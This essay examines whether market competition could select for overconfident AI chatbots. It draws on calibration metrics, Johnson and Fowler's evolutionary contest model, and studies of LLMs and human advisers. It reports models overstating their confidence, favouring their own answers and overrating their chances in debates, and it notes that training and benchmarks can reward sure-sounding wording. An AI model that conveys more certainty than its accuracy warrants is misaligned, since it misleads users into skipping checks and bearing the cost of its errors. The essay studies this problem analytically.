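# Could competitive deployment select for overconfident AI systems?

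## Calibration, overconfidence and what selection would mean for AI

An AI system is overconfident when it conveys more certainty than its accuracy supports. Chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, often give wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones. Competition is one possible cause. If people prefer assistants that sound sure, and companies model new assistants on the ones people preferred, overconfidence could spread without anyone asking for it. It could also fail to spread if users notice the errors and switch to other assistants.

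Anyone who acts on an answer has to decide whether to check it first. Suppose a check costs $20 and acting on a wrong answer costs $200. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%, so an assistant that states 95% confidence gives the user a reason to skip the check. If such answers are right only 80% of the time, skipping the check saves $20 but loses $40 on average. The mathematician Terence Tao had this kind of waste in mind when he complained, in a February 2026 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, that "AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately" and are less useful for it.

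### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so researchers check calibration by grouping many answers by stated confidence. Here are 100 answers from an invented assistant.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Stated minus actual |
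|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | −10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | +10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | +20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gaps in the last column, ignoring their signs and weighting each by its group's share of the answers. Here it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points, or 0.15. Keeping the signs gives average overconfidence, which is 11 points because the assistant's mean confidence is 76% and 65% of its answers were right. This is lower than the ECE because the underconfidence in the top row offsets part of the overconfidence in the other two.

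The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 90%, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total before averaging and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the 15 wrong answers in the bottom row make up almost half of the total. The average is 0.25, the same score the assistant would have received by putting 50% on every answer.

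The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a model correctly estimates that its answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports a probability p, its expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. The penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when p = 0.7, and reporting 90% raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A test that only counts right answers lacks this property because it doesn't penalize unwarranted confidence. The ECE has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how one draws the groups. This is one reason why *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to compare 15 models.

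An assistant also needs more than calibration to be useful. If the invented assistant had given every answer 65% confidence, its ECE would have been zero, but those scores would not have helped its user decide which answers to check.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Psychologists long used "overconfidence" for several different errors, which Moore and Healy distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). A student who believes she got five of ten quiz questions right, but got three, overestimates her performance. If she thinks she came top when half the class beat her, she overplaces herself. Overprecision is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time. These errors don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people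 overestimate their scores yet rank themselves below others, and on easy tasks both tendencies reverse. Overprecision is more persistent.

Overprecision is the form of overconfidence most at issue in chatbot answers. Someone reading a claim about a drug interaction wants to know how far to trust it and has little interest in how the assistant ranks itself against others. The usual measurement, which asks a model how sure it is of a particular answer, cannot separate overprecision from overestimation, since a model that is too certain of an answer also overestimates its chance of being correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from research on people. The distinction matters more for theory, because the evolutionary model of contests concerns rivals who overestimate their own strength, and a result about strength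 may not hold for certainty about facts.

### What a model estimates and what reaches the reader

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a researcher with the right access can read off the probability of the answer the model chose. This probability is a kind of internal confidence. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that such probabilities predict accuracy fairly well. A typical user would not know how to access or interpret them, and sees only the confidence the model expresses through a percentage, a hedge such as "probably", or a firm tone.

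Models and people can also attach different probabilities to the same hedging word. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, describes a study in which he and his colleagues compared these probabilities. A model might use "likely" for 80% where a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. The reader is then less sure than the model's figure implies, so this mismatch is separate from overconfidence and can even mask it. The danger is clearer with "unlikely", because a doctor may think a side effect is rarer than the model's own usage implies. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which compared models with the results of 20 human studies, found that "possible" was the most variable expression and that a few models were no more coherent than chance when converting between words and numbers.

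Chatbots do not indicate by default how sure they are, as UC Irvine (2025) noted in reporting experiments with 301 participants. Cash and colleagues summarize that line of work as finding that people were more confident in the models' answers than the models' token probabilities indicated.

Users and raters can respond only to what they see, so under competition a model's wording could grow steadily more assured while its internal estimates stayed accurate.

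### What selection requires

Selection can favour overconfidence only if AI systems differ in expressed confidence, those differences affect their success, and successors inherit their predecessors' level of confidence.

AI models differ in how well calibrated they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a single-author audit from the company Toryx, tested several leading models on reading charts. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol both got 97.1% right, but their mean stated confidence was 89% and 98% respectively. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 98% confidence, but got 84% right. The models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test differed even more. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, five times Opus's 0.069.

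It is harder to establish that people's choice of system depends on its confidence. Confident systems may also be more accurate, in which case people who choose them are choosing accuracy, and the confidence is incidental. A clean test has to hold accuracy fixed. Also, a preference for confidence produces overconfidence only once systems' confidence exceeds their accuracy. Until then, it may simply correct underconfidence.

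AI models can inherit traits without genes. A new version may start from its predecessor's parameters or reuse its training data, and a rival firm can imitate a model's manner.

Where all of this holds, even a weak preference compounds. Suppose two assistants are each right 75% of the time, but one states 75% confidence and the other 90%, and users choose the overconfident one in 55% of head-to-head comparisons. If the ratio of their market shares is multiplied by 55/45 in each generation, the overconfident design goes from half the market to about 88% in ten generations. If users then learn of the errors and their preference reverses, its share falls by the same arithmetic. The outcome therefore depends largely on how quickly errors come to light compared with how quickly developers copy designs.

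Selection for overconfidence could happen in four places. The earliest is preference training, which takes place before release. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. Usually, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters even slightly prefer confident wording, the reward model can learn to score it higher, and researchers have found reward models with this bias.

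Selection can also happen through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and through public rankings of models. Both influence which versions developers keep and advertise, and where only right answers count, a lucky guess scores higher than "I don't know". Users add pressure when they pick one product over another or cancel a subscription, and vendors can study what sells and build more of it. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, told Axios, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, that developers optimise for things like speed, user satisfaction and helpfulness, none of which is the same as truth.

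### How overconfident models are now

Language models are overconfident on average, by an amount that depends heavily on the task. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions and found mean confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The models were more overconfident on harder questions. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, then estimated the chance that the guess was within a set margin. The researchers checked these estimates against official life tables. With a margin of one year, the models estimated a 34% chance of being right when the true chance was 10%. With a margin of 20 years they were underconfident, estimating 81% when the true chance was 92%.

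Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a newer one, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that survived an audit, its estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Solving nine open conjectures is still a considerable feat, and the model did better on the problems it rated highest, solving 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. Its estimates were nevertheless poor as probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.351. The design probably exaggerates the overestimation, because a model that selects problems using its own estimates will favour those it overrates. The test also measures overestimation of future success,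 which is not quite the same as excess certainty in an answer already given.

People make similar mistakes, and they are not always better calibrated than chatbots. Cash and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, gave several chatbots and human volunteers the same five tasks. ChatGPT predicted that it would get 67% of American football results right and got 66%. In a drawing-recognition game, Gemini predicted that it would recognise ten of 20 sketches, recognised about one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. People predicted an average of 13.1, scored 12.4, and afterwards lowered their estimate to 12.9. The university's summary, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, concludes that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. The paper's results are more mixed. On a 22-question trivia test, two Claude models' estimates moved closer to their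 true scores after they finished, while people's did not, and one of the two models, Claude Sonnet, underestimated its score throughout.

### Overconfidence without a market

None of these figures shows where the excess confidence comes from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on that question. It compares two versions of six models with freely downloadable parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version was trained further to act as an assistant. On MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19. Formatting the questions as a chat raised the error to 0.22.

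They then kept the answer the same and changed only who appeared to have given it. They showed the tuned model a question with one of its four options as the answer, either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's, and measured its confidence that the answer was right. Confidence was higher for answers in the model's own turn, by an average of 16 points when the researchers read the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it picked from seven phrases running from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2, a commercial model, was also more confident in answers in its own turn, by 8 to 22 points. Only one option could be right, but confidence in the four options in the model's own turn added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

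Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. In their interpretation, the model treats having produced an answer as a reason to believe it. However, they presented every option to the model as its own answer, including options it would never have chosen. The experiment therefore measures the effect of attribution, and only indirectly the confidence a user meets in practice.

Overconfidence may instead come from how models learn and how they judge their own text, which would explain it without competitive selection. Michael and colleagues describe two more causes that do not require selection. First, if confidence tracks accuracy only loosely, it varies less than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Second, a model cannot allow for relevant facts that it does not know it lacks.

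The rival account does not rule out selection. Base models were much better calibrated than tuned ones, and tuning usually includes both preference training and imitation of written examples. Comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of the two. The researchers also could not test base models for ownership bias, because those models have no conversation turns to swap, so tuning may have introduced the bias.

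Overconfidence in deployed models therefore does not show that competition caused it. To show selection, researchers must compare equally accurate systems that differ in expressed confidence, and find that people or scoring methods favour the more confident ones. They must also find that confidence rises from one round of training or choice to the next, and that it rises more than it does when they remove the reward for confidence.

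## A contest over a resource: when overestimating oneself pays

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) models rivals who must each decide whether to claim something valuable at the risk of a fight. In the model, selection favours overconfidence over accurate beliefs whenever the prize is worth enough compared with the harm from fighting, even though overconfident rivals start fights that they lose.

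### The rules of the contest

Two contestants, i and j, meet over a resource worth r. Each has a capability θ, and the more capable one wins any fight. If both claim the resource, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the winner takes the resource. If only one claims it, that contestant takes it without a fight. If neither claims it, both get nothing.

Each contestant sees its rival's capability with an error, ν, which is equally likely to be +ε or −ε. Johnson and Fowler scale capability so that the gap between two random contestants has a standard deviation of 1, which makes an ε of 0.1 a small error. Each contestant also adds a bias, k, to its own capability. An unbiased contestant has k = 0, an overconfident one has a positive k and an underconfident one a negative k. Contestant i claims the resource if it seems to itself to be the stronger:

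θ_i + k_i > θ_j + ν_i

This rule takes no account of r or c, and the main objection to the model turns on that.

Johnson and Fowler measure success by expected fitness, the average payoff over all possible outcomes:

E(f) = p_O·r + p_W(r − c) − p_L·c

Here p_O is the chance of taking the resource unopposed, p_W the chance of fighting and winning, and p_L the chance of fighting and losing. Fitter strategies spread through reproduction, learning or imitation.

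Contestants can't observe each other's k, so an overconfident contestant can't scare others off. Any advantage has to come from its own choices about when to claim the resource.

### Why a small overestimate pays

Suppose everyone is unbiased except one newcomer with k = ε. Its bias cancels an error that makes the rival look stronger than it is, and doubles the effect of an error that makes the rival look weaker. The newcomer therefore claims whenever it is stronger, and half the time when it is weaker by less than 2ε. The table compares this newcomer with an unbiased one facing the same unbiased rival.

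| Newcomer's true position | Rival claims | Unbiased newcomer claims | Overconfident newcomer claims | Average gain from overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger by more than ε | never | always | always | 0 |
| Stronger by less than ε | half the time | half the time | always | (r − c/2)/2 |
| Weaker by less than ε | half the time | half the time | half the time | 0 |
| Weaker by ε to 2ε | always | never | half the time | −c/2 |
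| Weaker by more than 2ε | always | never | never | 0 |

Overconfidence changes the outcome in two of the rows. When the newcomer is slightly stronger, a claim always wins r and leads to a fight half the time, so it is worth r − c/2 on average. An unbiased newcomer makes the claim only half the time, while an overconfident one always does, so overconfidence gains it (r − c/2)/2 on average. When the newcomer is weaker by ε to 2ε, overconfidence leads it into a losing fight half the time, so it loses c/2 on average.

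If ε is small, a gap of 0 to ε in the newcomer's favour is about as likely as a gap of ε to 2ε against it, so the gain and the loss can simply be added:

(r − c/2)/2 − c/2 = r/2 − 3c/4

This is positive when r/c is above 3/2. With a prize of 3 and a fighting cost of 1, the newcomer gains 1.25 in one band and loses 0.5 in the other, for a net gain of 0.75. If the prize is also worth 1, it gains 0.25 and loses 0.5, for a net loss of 0.25. (To get the change in overall fitness, one multiplies by the chance of landing in either band, which is about 0.4ε if capabilities follow a normal distribution.)

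Larger errors lower the bar. In Johnson and Fowler's general formula, the newcomer does better when r/c exceeds

1/2 + [Φ(2ε) − Φ(ε)] / [Φ(ε) − 1/2]

where Φ(x) is the chance that the capability gap is below x. The fraction compares how common the losing band is with how common the winning band is. It is close to 1 for tiny errors, which gives 3/2 again. At ε = 1 it is about 0.4, because large gaps are rarer than small ones, and the threshold falls to about 0.9. So the less contestants know about each other, the smaller the prize needed to make overconfidence pay.

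The newcomer's success may not benefit the population. Once everyone has k = ε, the stronger contestant always claims, so no resource goes unclaimed. But for small errors, fights are about four times as common as among unbiased contestants. Johnson and Fowler's payoff formulas imply that the average contestant is better off than in an unbiased population only if r/c is above 6. When r/c is between 3/2 and 6, selection makes everyone overconfident and leaves them worse off on average.

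### Other equilibria and other kinds of error

Above the 3/2 threshold, the only equilibrium is a population in which everyone has k = ε, meaning that no rare newcomer with a different bias can do better. Biases larger than ε fail because the extra fights they cause are all losses.

When r/c is between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident contestants (k = ε) can coexist with underconfident ones (k = −ε). The overconfident share is (3r − c)/(r + 2c), or two thirds when the prize equals the cost. An unbiased population can also be stable in this range if errors are small enough. The largest ε at which this is possible is about 1.34, when r/c is near 0.71. The population's starting mix determines which of the two equilibria it reaches. At r = c, a lone overconfident newcomer fails among unbiased contestants, but a population that starts with very mixed levels of confidence can end up with an overconfident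 majority.

Below 1/3, selection favors underconfidence. All contestants can have k = −ε or, if errors are moderate, unbiased contestants can coexist with very underconfident ones that have k = −2ε.

Johnson and Fowler assumed an error of exactly ε to keep the algebra manageable, but they also ran simulations with normally distributed errors. In one version, they paired 1,000 contestants at random and let each survive with a probability that depended on its payoff. They replaced those that died with copies of survivors, and occasionally introduced a contestant with a random bias. Overconfidence was the only equilibrium once r/c exceeded about 0.7, so it can win even when the resource is worth less than the cost of a fight. Below that threshold, underconfidence won, and an unbiased population was stable only exactly at the threshold. Larger errors produced larger biases in both directions.

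The 0.7 threshold held when three contestants competed instead of two. It fell when fighting harmed the winner less than the loser, to about 0.6 if the winner suffered 80% of the loser's harm and to about 0.45 if it suffered 20%. The claiming rule does not take the prize's value into account, but fights are still more frequent where prizes are more valuable because selection favours bolder contestants there.

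Biologists have long studied such contests with a simpler model, the Hawk-Dove game. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, while doves only display and retreat if attacked. If the benefit of winning exceeds the harm from an injury, hawks take over. Otherwise the population settles into a mixture, which helps explain why animals with horns or sharp teeth rarely kill each other. Johnson and Fowler's model contains this game as a special case. A hawk is a contestant with infinite k, who always claims, and a dove has a k of minus infinity and never claims. A moderately overconfident contestant can invade a population of hawks, doves or a mixture of both. It claims resources that a dove would leave, and it avoids fights that a hawk would lose by backing away from rivals that look far too strong. Selection in the model therefore favours a limited overestimate that still responds to evidence.

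### Overconfident states at war

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, tested overconfidence in a more complicated setting, a simulation in which 50 states fight over territory on a map of 900 provinces. A state with resources R judges its own strength to be αR, so a state with α = 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is. The starting values of α have a median of 1, so the initial population is unbiased as a whole. As in Johnson and Fowler's model, a state's inflated view of itself does not mislead its rivals. Here, states see their neighbours' true strength.

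In each round, states collect resources from their provinces and look for the neighbour they have the best chance of beating. They attack if they put that chance above 50%, and divide their resources among all the wars they are in. The outcome of a war depends on actual resources and some luck, and the winner takes a province from the loser. When a war breaks up a state, the new states inherit its level of confidence.

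Overconfident states came to dominate, even under large changes to the map and other settings. In one typical run, the prevailing strategy was for states to overestimate their resources about fourfold, although extremely confident states did badly. Johnson and colleagues give three reasons why overconfidence succeeded. Overconfident states fight more wars, which the researchers compare to buying more lottery tickets. Many of these states are destroyed, but a few win several wars in a row, using resources from the provinces they gain to fight the next one. Overconfident states also tend to attack the same weak neighbour at the same time, without planning to, which forces it to split its defences. The simulation does not allow defensive alliances, which could have protected weak states and reduced the advantage of overconfidence.

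The remaining reason concerns the 50% threshold. If states attack only when they think their chance of winning is much better than even, unbiased states pass up wars they would probably win, and overconfidence partly corrects this. If states will attack at worse than even odds, underconfidence does better. The best level of confidence therefore depends on the state's decision rule.

The lottery effect differs from the mechanism in Johnson and Fowler's model, where an overconfident strategy spreads because its average payoff is higher. In the war simulation, most runs ended with a single surviving state. A bold strategy can produce that survivor even if most states using it perish, because its results are more extreme in both directions.

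Evidence from people supports the assumption that overconfidence leads to more claims. In experimental war games that Johnson and others reported in 2006, overconfident players were more likely to attack opponents without provocation. This doesn't show that they benefit from the extra attacks, and historical figures that Johnson and colleagues cite give some reason to doubt it. States that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and a majority since 1945. These figures do not separate overconfident aggressors from others, and starting wars can be worthwhile even with a poor record if victories are valuable enough. Still, the figures are compatible with Johnson and Fowler's suggestion that a once beneficial bias may have become harmful as the losses from conflict grew.

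### Bold behaviour without false beliefs

Critics object that boldness can be advantageous even when no one holds a false belief. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) distinguish cognitive biases, which affect what an individual believes, from outcome biases, which affect what it does. They argue that cognitive biases can be optimal while outcome biases are suboptimal, and that explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict do not adequately address this difference.

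The objection has force because the "unbiased" contestant in Johnson and Fowler's model is not a fully rational one. It judges its own strength correctly, but then claims whenever it seems stronger and never when it seems weaker, however large the prize. Compare a contestant that has accurate beliefs and also weighs costs and benefits. Suppose its rival looks slightly stronger, by less than ε. The contestant knows that its perception is off by ε in one direction or the other. For small ε, it is about equally likely to be stronger by less than ε, in which case a claim is worth r − c/2 on average, or weaker by ε to 2ε, in which case a claim costs it c. The expected value of claiming is

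½(r − c/2) − ½c = r/2 − 3c/4

The evolutionary calculation gave the same figure. When r/c is above 3/2, the accurate contestant claims the resource even when it looks weaker, as the overconfident one does, but it judges its chances correctly. A similar calculation against an unbiased rival gives the lower threshold. If the contestant looks slightly stronger, claiming is worth (3r − c)/4, so it should hold back when r/c is below 1/3, as an underconfident contestant would.

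On this reading, selection in the model favours boldness when prizes are large relative to costs, and false belief is only one way to produce boldness. Johnson and Fowler partly accept this. They show that their overconfident contestants behave as if they were calculating the expected payoff of a risky choice and comparing it with a required premium, and they regard overconfidence as a short cut to the same behaviour.

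*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), a companion article in the same journal issue, explains why evolution might favour the short cut of a fixed bias. Animals and people rarely know the probabilities and potential losses they face, and combining them takes effort and invites further mistakes. A fixed bias may take less effort and allow faster action. It may also be easier to evolve, either because existing mental machinery can produce it or because every small step towards it improves fitness, whereas the route to a better solution might pass through worse ones. The article argues that when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, a good decision-maker makes the less harmful one more often. Its example is the smoke alarm, which manufacturers make sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast because missing a real fire is much worse.

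The smoke alarm also illustrates the critics' point, since its sensitivity determines when it acts and involves no mistaken belief about fires. Castellano (2015), in *Bayes’ rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, attributes the disagreement to different starting points. Johnson and Fowler start with a simple decision rule and ask which bias makes it work best. Marshall and colleagues want theorists to derive the optimal rule first and then look for workable approximations. Whether false beliefs are needed therefore depends on what limits the decision-maker. McKay and Efferson (2010) reached a compatible conclusion with their own model in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. According to Johnson and Blumstein's article, they found that departures from rational belief can be adaptive when something constrains how individuals update their beliefs.

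A further reply applies only to games, where the best action depends on what others do. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* describes groups whose members learn which of two actions to take. If they learn from their true payoffs, those who end up with the more selfish action do better than the rest. Selection then favours individuals who value that action above its true worth. This bias concerns how individuals value rewards, not how strong they think they are, but the result shows that accurate evaluation can put a learner at a disadvantage.

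The empirical case is also disputed. Anneli Jefferson argues that the existing data on optimism are difficult to match to the theory that biases arise because some mistakes do more harm than others, and that some of the evidence contradicts it.

The objection allows for an AI system that is both bold and honest. An agent could attempt a task that it gives a 30% chance of success, because failure would do little harm, and report the 30% accurately. Developers can set the threshold for acting separately from the confidence a system reports, which evolution may not have been able to do with animals. But training, like evolution, proceeds by small improvements, and if it rewards only the attempt, a model might learn to overestimate itself more easily than it learns to act at a lower threshold.

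### How far the model applies to AI

An AI vendor can resemble a contestant with a high r/c. It earns revenue when customers rely on its product, but it may bear little of the cost when an answer is wrong. In the opening example, a mistake cost the user $200, and the vendor might lose nothing. If r is the vendor's revenue and c is its share of the damage, r/c could be far above any threshold in the model.

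This comparison leaves out most of what happens when a chatbot answers questions. In the model, capability decides every fight, and there are no customers to choose a contestant because it sounds surer. A chatbot's confidence can attract users only because they see it, as when it serves as a signal to buyers of advice. Users can also leave if they find out they were misled, whereas the only penalty for overconfidence in the model is losing a fight. An AI provider that expects to deal with the same users again has a strategic reason for restraint that the contestants lack.

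Overconfidence would also benefit a contestant and a chatbot's vendor in different ways. A contestant that overestimates its strength claims prizes it would otherwise have left alone, and it wins some of them. A chatbot that states 95% confidence in a claim about a drug interaction instead of 80% is no more likely to be right, so any benefit to the vendor has to come from how the reader reacts.

*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) extended the model by letting contestants bluff as well as deceive themselves. Bluffing tended to evolve to a higher level than overconfidence but was less resistant to punishment. An assistant that expresses more certainty than its internal probabilities support is closer to bluffing than to self-deception. If the result carried over to assistants, exaggerated wording would spread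 readily where nobody penalised it, and penalties would be comparatively effective against it. However, the model still describes contests between rivals, without a customer who wants the truth.

The original model fits AI agents better when they compete directly for something, such as a job, a contract or computing time. Suppose two agents can each claim a job worth $30. If both claim it, each must spend $10 on a trial run, and the better one gets the job. The job is worth three times the cost of the trial run (r/c = 3), so an agent that slightly overrates itself would earn more than an unbiased one following the same simple rule. If developers then copied the agents that earned the most, overconfidence would spread even if no user preferred a confident tone. An agent that accounted for the cost of the trial run could earn as much with accurate beliefs.

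In such contests, revealing errors would not be enough to eliminate overconfidence. A losing claim is exposed immediately, and the calculation already includes the resulting loss, c. Overconfidence survives because the extra wins outweigh the extra losses. Selection for it would weaken if c grew relative to the prize, or if agents could judge one another more accurately. In the basic model, the favoured bias equals ε, so it shrinks along with the error in those judgments.

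### Language models that expect to win

Language models overestimate themselves in at least one kind of direct contest. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each speech the models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. They ran 60 debates between different models and three more sets of 60 in which each model debated a copy of itself.

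| Setting | Mean confidence after opening | Mean confidence after final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Copies, each shown the other's stated confidence | 63.5% | 74.2% |

One side wins each debate, so confidence averaged over both sides should be 50%. It started well above 50% in three of the four settings and ended above 50% in all four. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. Each model stated its confidence before reading its opponent's latest speech, so the two had different information and could occasionally both have good reason to expect a win. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go slightly too far when they call this logically impossible. But different information doesn't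 explain why confidence was above 50% on average. It also doesn't explain why confidence rose during the debates, since hearing the other side's arguments should not make both sides surer on average.

People also overestimate their chances of winning. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, American college debaters put their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. The models' confidence rose less when the researchers asked them to consider why their opponent might win, from 67% to 70% over the debate.

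The experiment cannot show whether overconfidence helped debaters win, because the verdicts were unreliable. The AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates. The side opposing the motion also won about 70% of the time.

Johnson and Fowler's result depends on contestants being able to decline a contest, which the debates also didn't allow. Their overconfident contestants gain by claiming resources that more cautious ones would leave, whereas the debating models had to compete whatever they thought of their chances and faced no penalty for losing. Prasad and Nguyen mention the evolutionary model among possible explanations for the overconfidence they found, but the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured could also contribute, since each model was judging speeches it had just written. Testing whether overconfidence helps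 would require letting agents decline a contest, penalizing them for losing, and comparing how much the more and less confident ones gain.

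## Human advisers competing to sell their guesses

People who sell advice have customers to impress, unlike the contestants in Johnson and Fowler's model. In small laboratory markets run by psychologists, volunteers buy guesses from one another, and the more confident advisers sell more. How long their advantage lasts depends on how easily buyers can find out who was wrong.

### A market for guesses about weight

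*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports three experiments on whether competition for customers makes advisers more overconfident. Moore described the work at a conference in 2009, and that year the investment blog Crossing Wall Street reproduced a *New Scientist* report of it in *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs and received cash for correct guesses. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers.

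Advisers gave their guesses as percentages spread over ranges of weight. *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) gives the example of one adviser who puts 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each neighbouring range, and a more confident one who puts 100% on 170–179. Before choosing an adviser, the guessers saw each adviser's percentages but not the weights they belonged to, so they could tell how confident each adviser was but not what weight the adviser had guessed.

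The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start. As the game went on, advisers concentrated their percentages on fewer ranges but did not become more accurate. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but advisers' confidence influenced their choices more.

The buyers' rule of choosing the most confident adviser was reasonable. If every adviser were calibrated, the most confident one would also be the most likely to be right. Moore said that following the most confident person often makes sense, because people tend to give narrower ranges on subjects they know better. The rule fails when advisers learn that they can sell more by stating higher percentages.

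In the second experiment, Radzevick and Moore paired each adviser with a single customer, who could only buy the advice or decline it. Advisers were still overconfident, and overconfidence still helped them sell. But they were less overconfident than advisers with rivals, and their precision no longer rose from round to round. This is probably because a lone adviser only has to seem worth the price, and gains little by sounding surer than that. With four advisers, the sale tends to go to whoever sounds surest. An adviser who claims 85% confidence loses to one who claims 90%, who loses to one who claims 95%, so claims can keep rising until they reach 100%.

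Competition had the same effect in the third experiment, where advisers differed in quality. This matters because buyers in a real market have a reason to look for better advisers, which one might expect to limit advisers' confidence.

The weight-guessing market comes close to showing selection for overconfidence. Confidence rose from round to round, and stopped rising when the researchers removed the rivals. However, the same advisers stayed in the market throughout and adjusted their behaviour, so the trait spread through learning rather than through advisers copying or replacing one another. The design also pushed buyers towards confidence by hiding the guesses. Chatbot users, by contrast, see the whole answer and can sometimes tell that it is wrong.

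Radzevick and Moore held the customers largely responsible. In a passage quoted in Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021), they write that customers who reward confidence without adequately penalising errors are "getting what they paid for". Other experiments have examined whether customers do penalise errors too little.

### Why confidence looks like accuracy

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave the name "confidence heuristic" to the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, they had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other always predicted the same direction as the first but with about 15 points more confidence. Two thirds of the students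 said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Students also thought that this adviser was more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions, although both advisers had been correct 18 times out of 24.

The students may have preferred the overconfident adviser because that adviser was more often closer to the outcome. Suppose the calibrated adviser says 75% for every stock and the overconfident one says 90%. The overconfident adviser is closer whenever their shared prediction is right, which happens 18 times in 24. The calibrated adviser still has the better Brier score, 0.19 to 0.21 (lower is better), because an error at 90% is penalised much more heavily than an error at 75%. But a student who kept a rough tally of which adviser came closer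 would favour the overconfident one by 18 to 6. Price and Stone themselves suggest that students may have preferred this adviser because more extreme judgments were easier to tell apart.

If the students were keeping such a tally, showing them the outcomes would not have changed their preference unless they also penalised confident errors more heavily than cautious ones.

### When buyers see the errors

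In some settings, people penalise confident errors more heavily than tentative ones. In experiments from 2007 and 2008, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues gave participants hypothetical eyewitness testimony. A mistake badly damaged a confident witness's credibility, but did less damage to that of a witness who had admitted doubt. Participants also became less willing to believe the confident witness about other memories. These results support the calibration hypothesis, according to which people assume speakers are calibrated until they see evidence otherwise. Until an error comes to light, this hypothesis and the confidence heuristic both predict that people will believe the confident speaker.

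In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested the two ideas against each other with another weight-guessing task. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by spreading probabilities over 14 ten-pound bands. Each participant then received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser named one band and a confidence level, and the participant could revise the estimate. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

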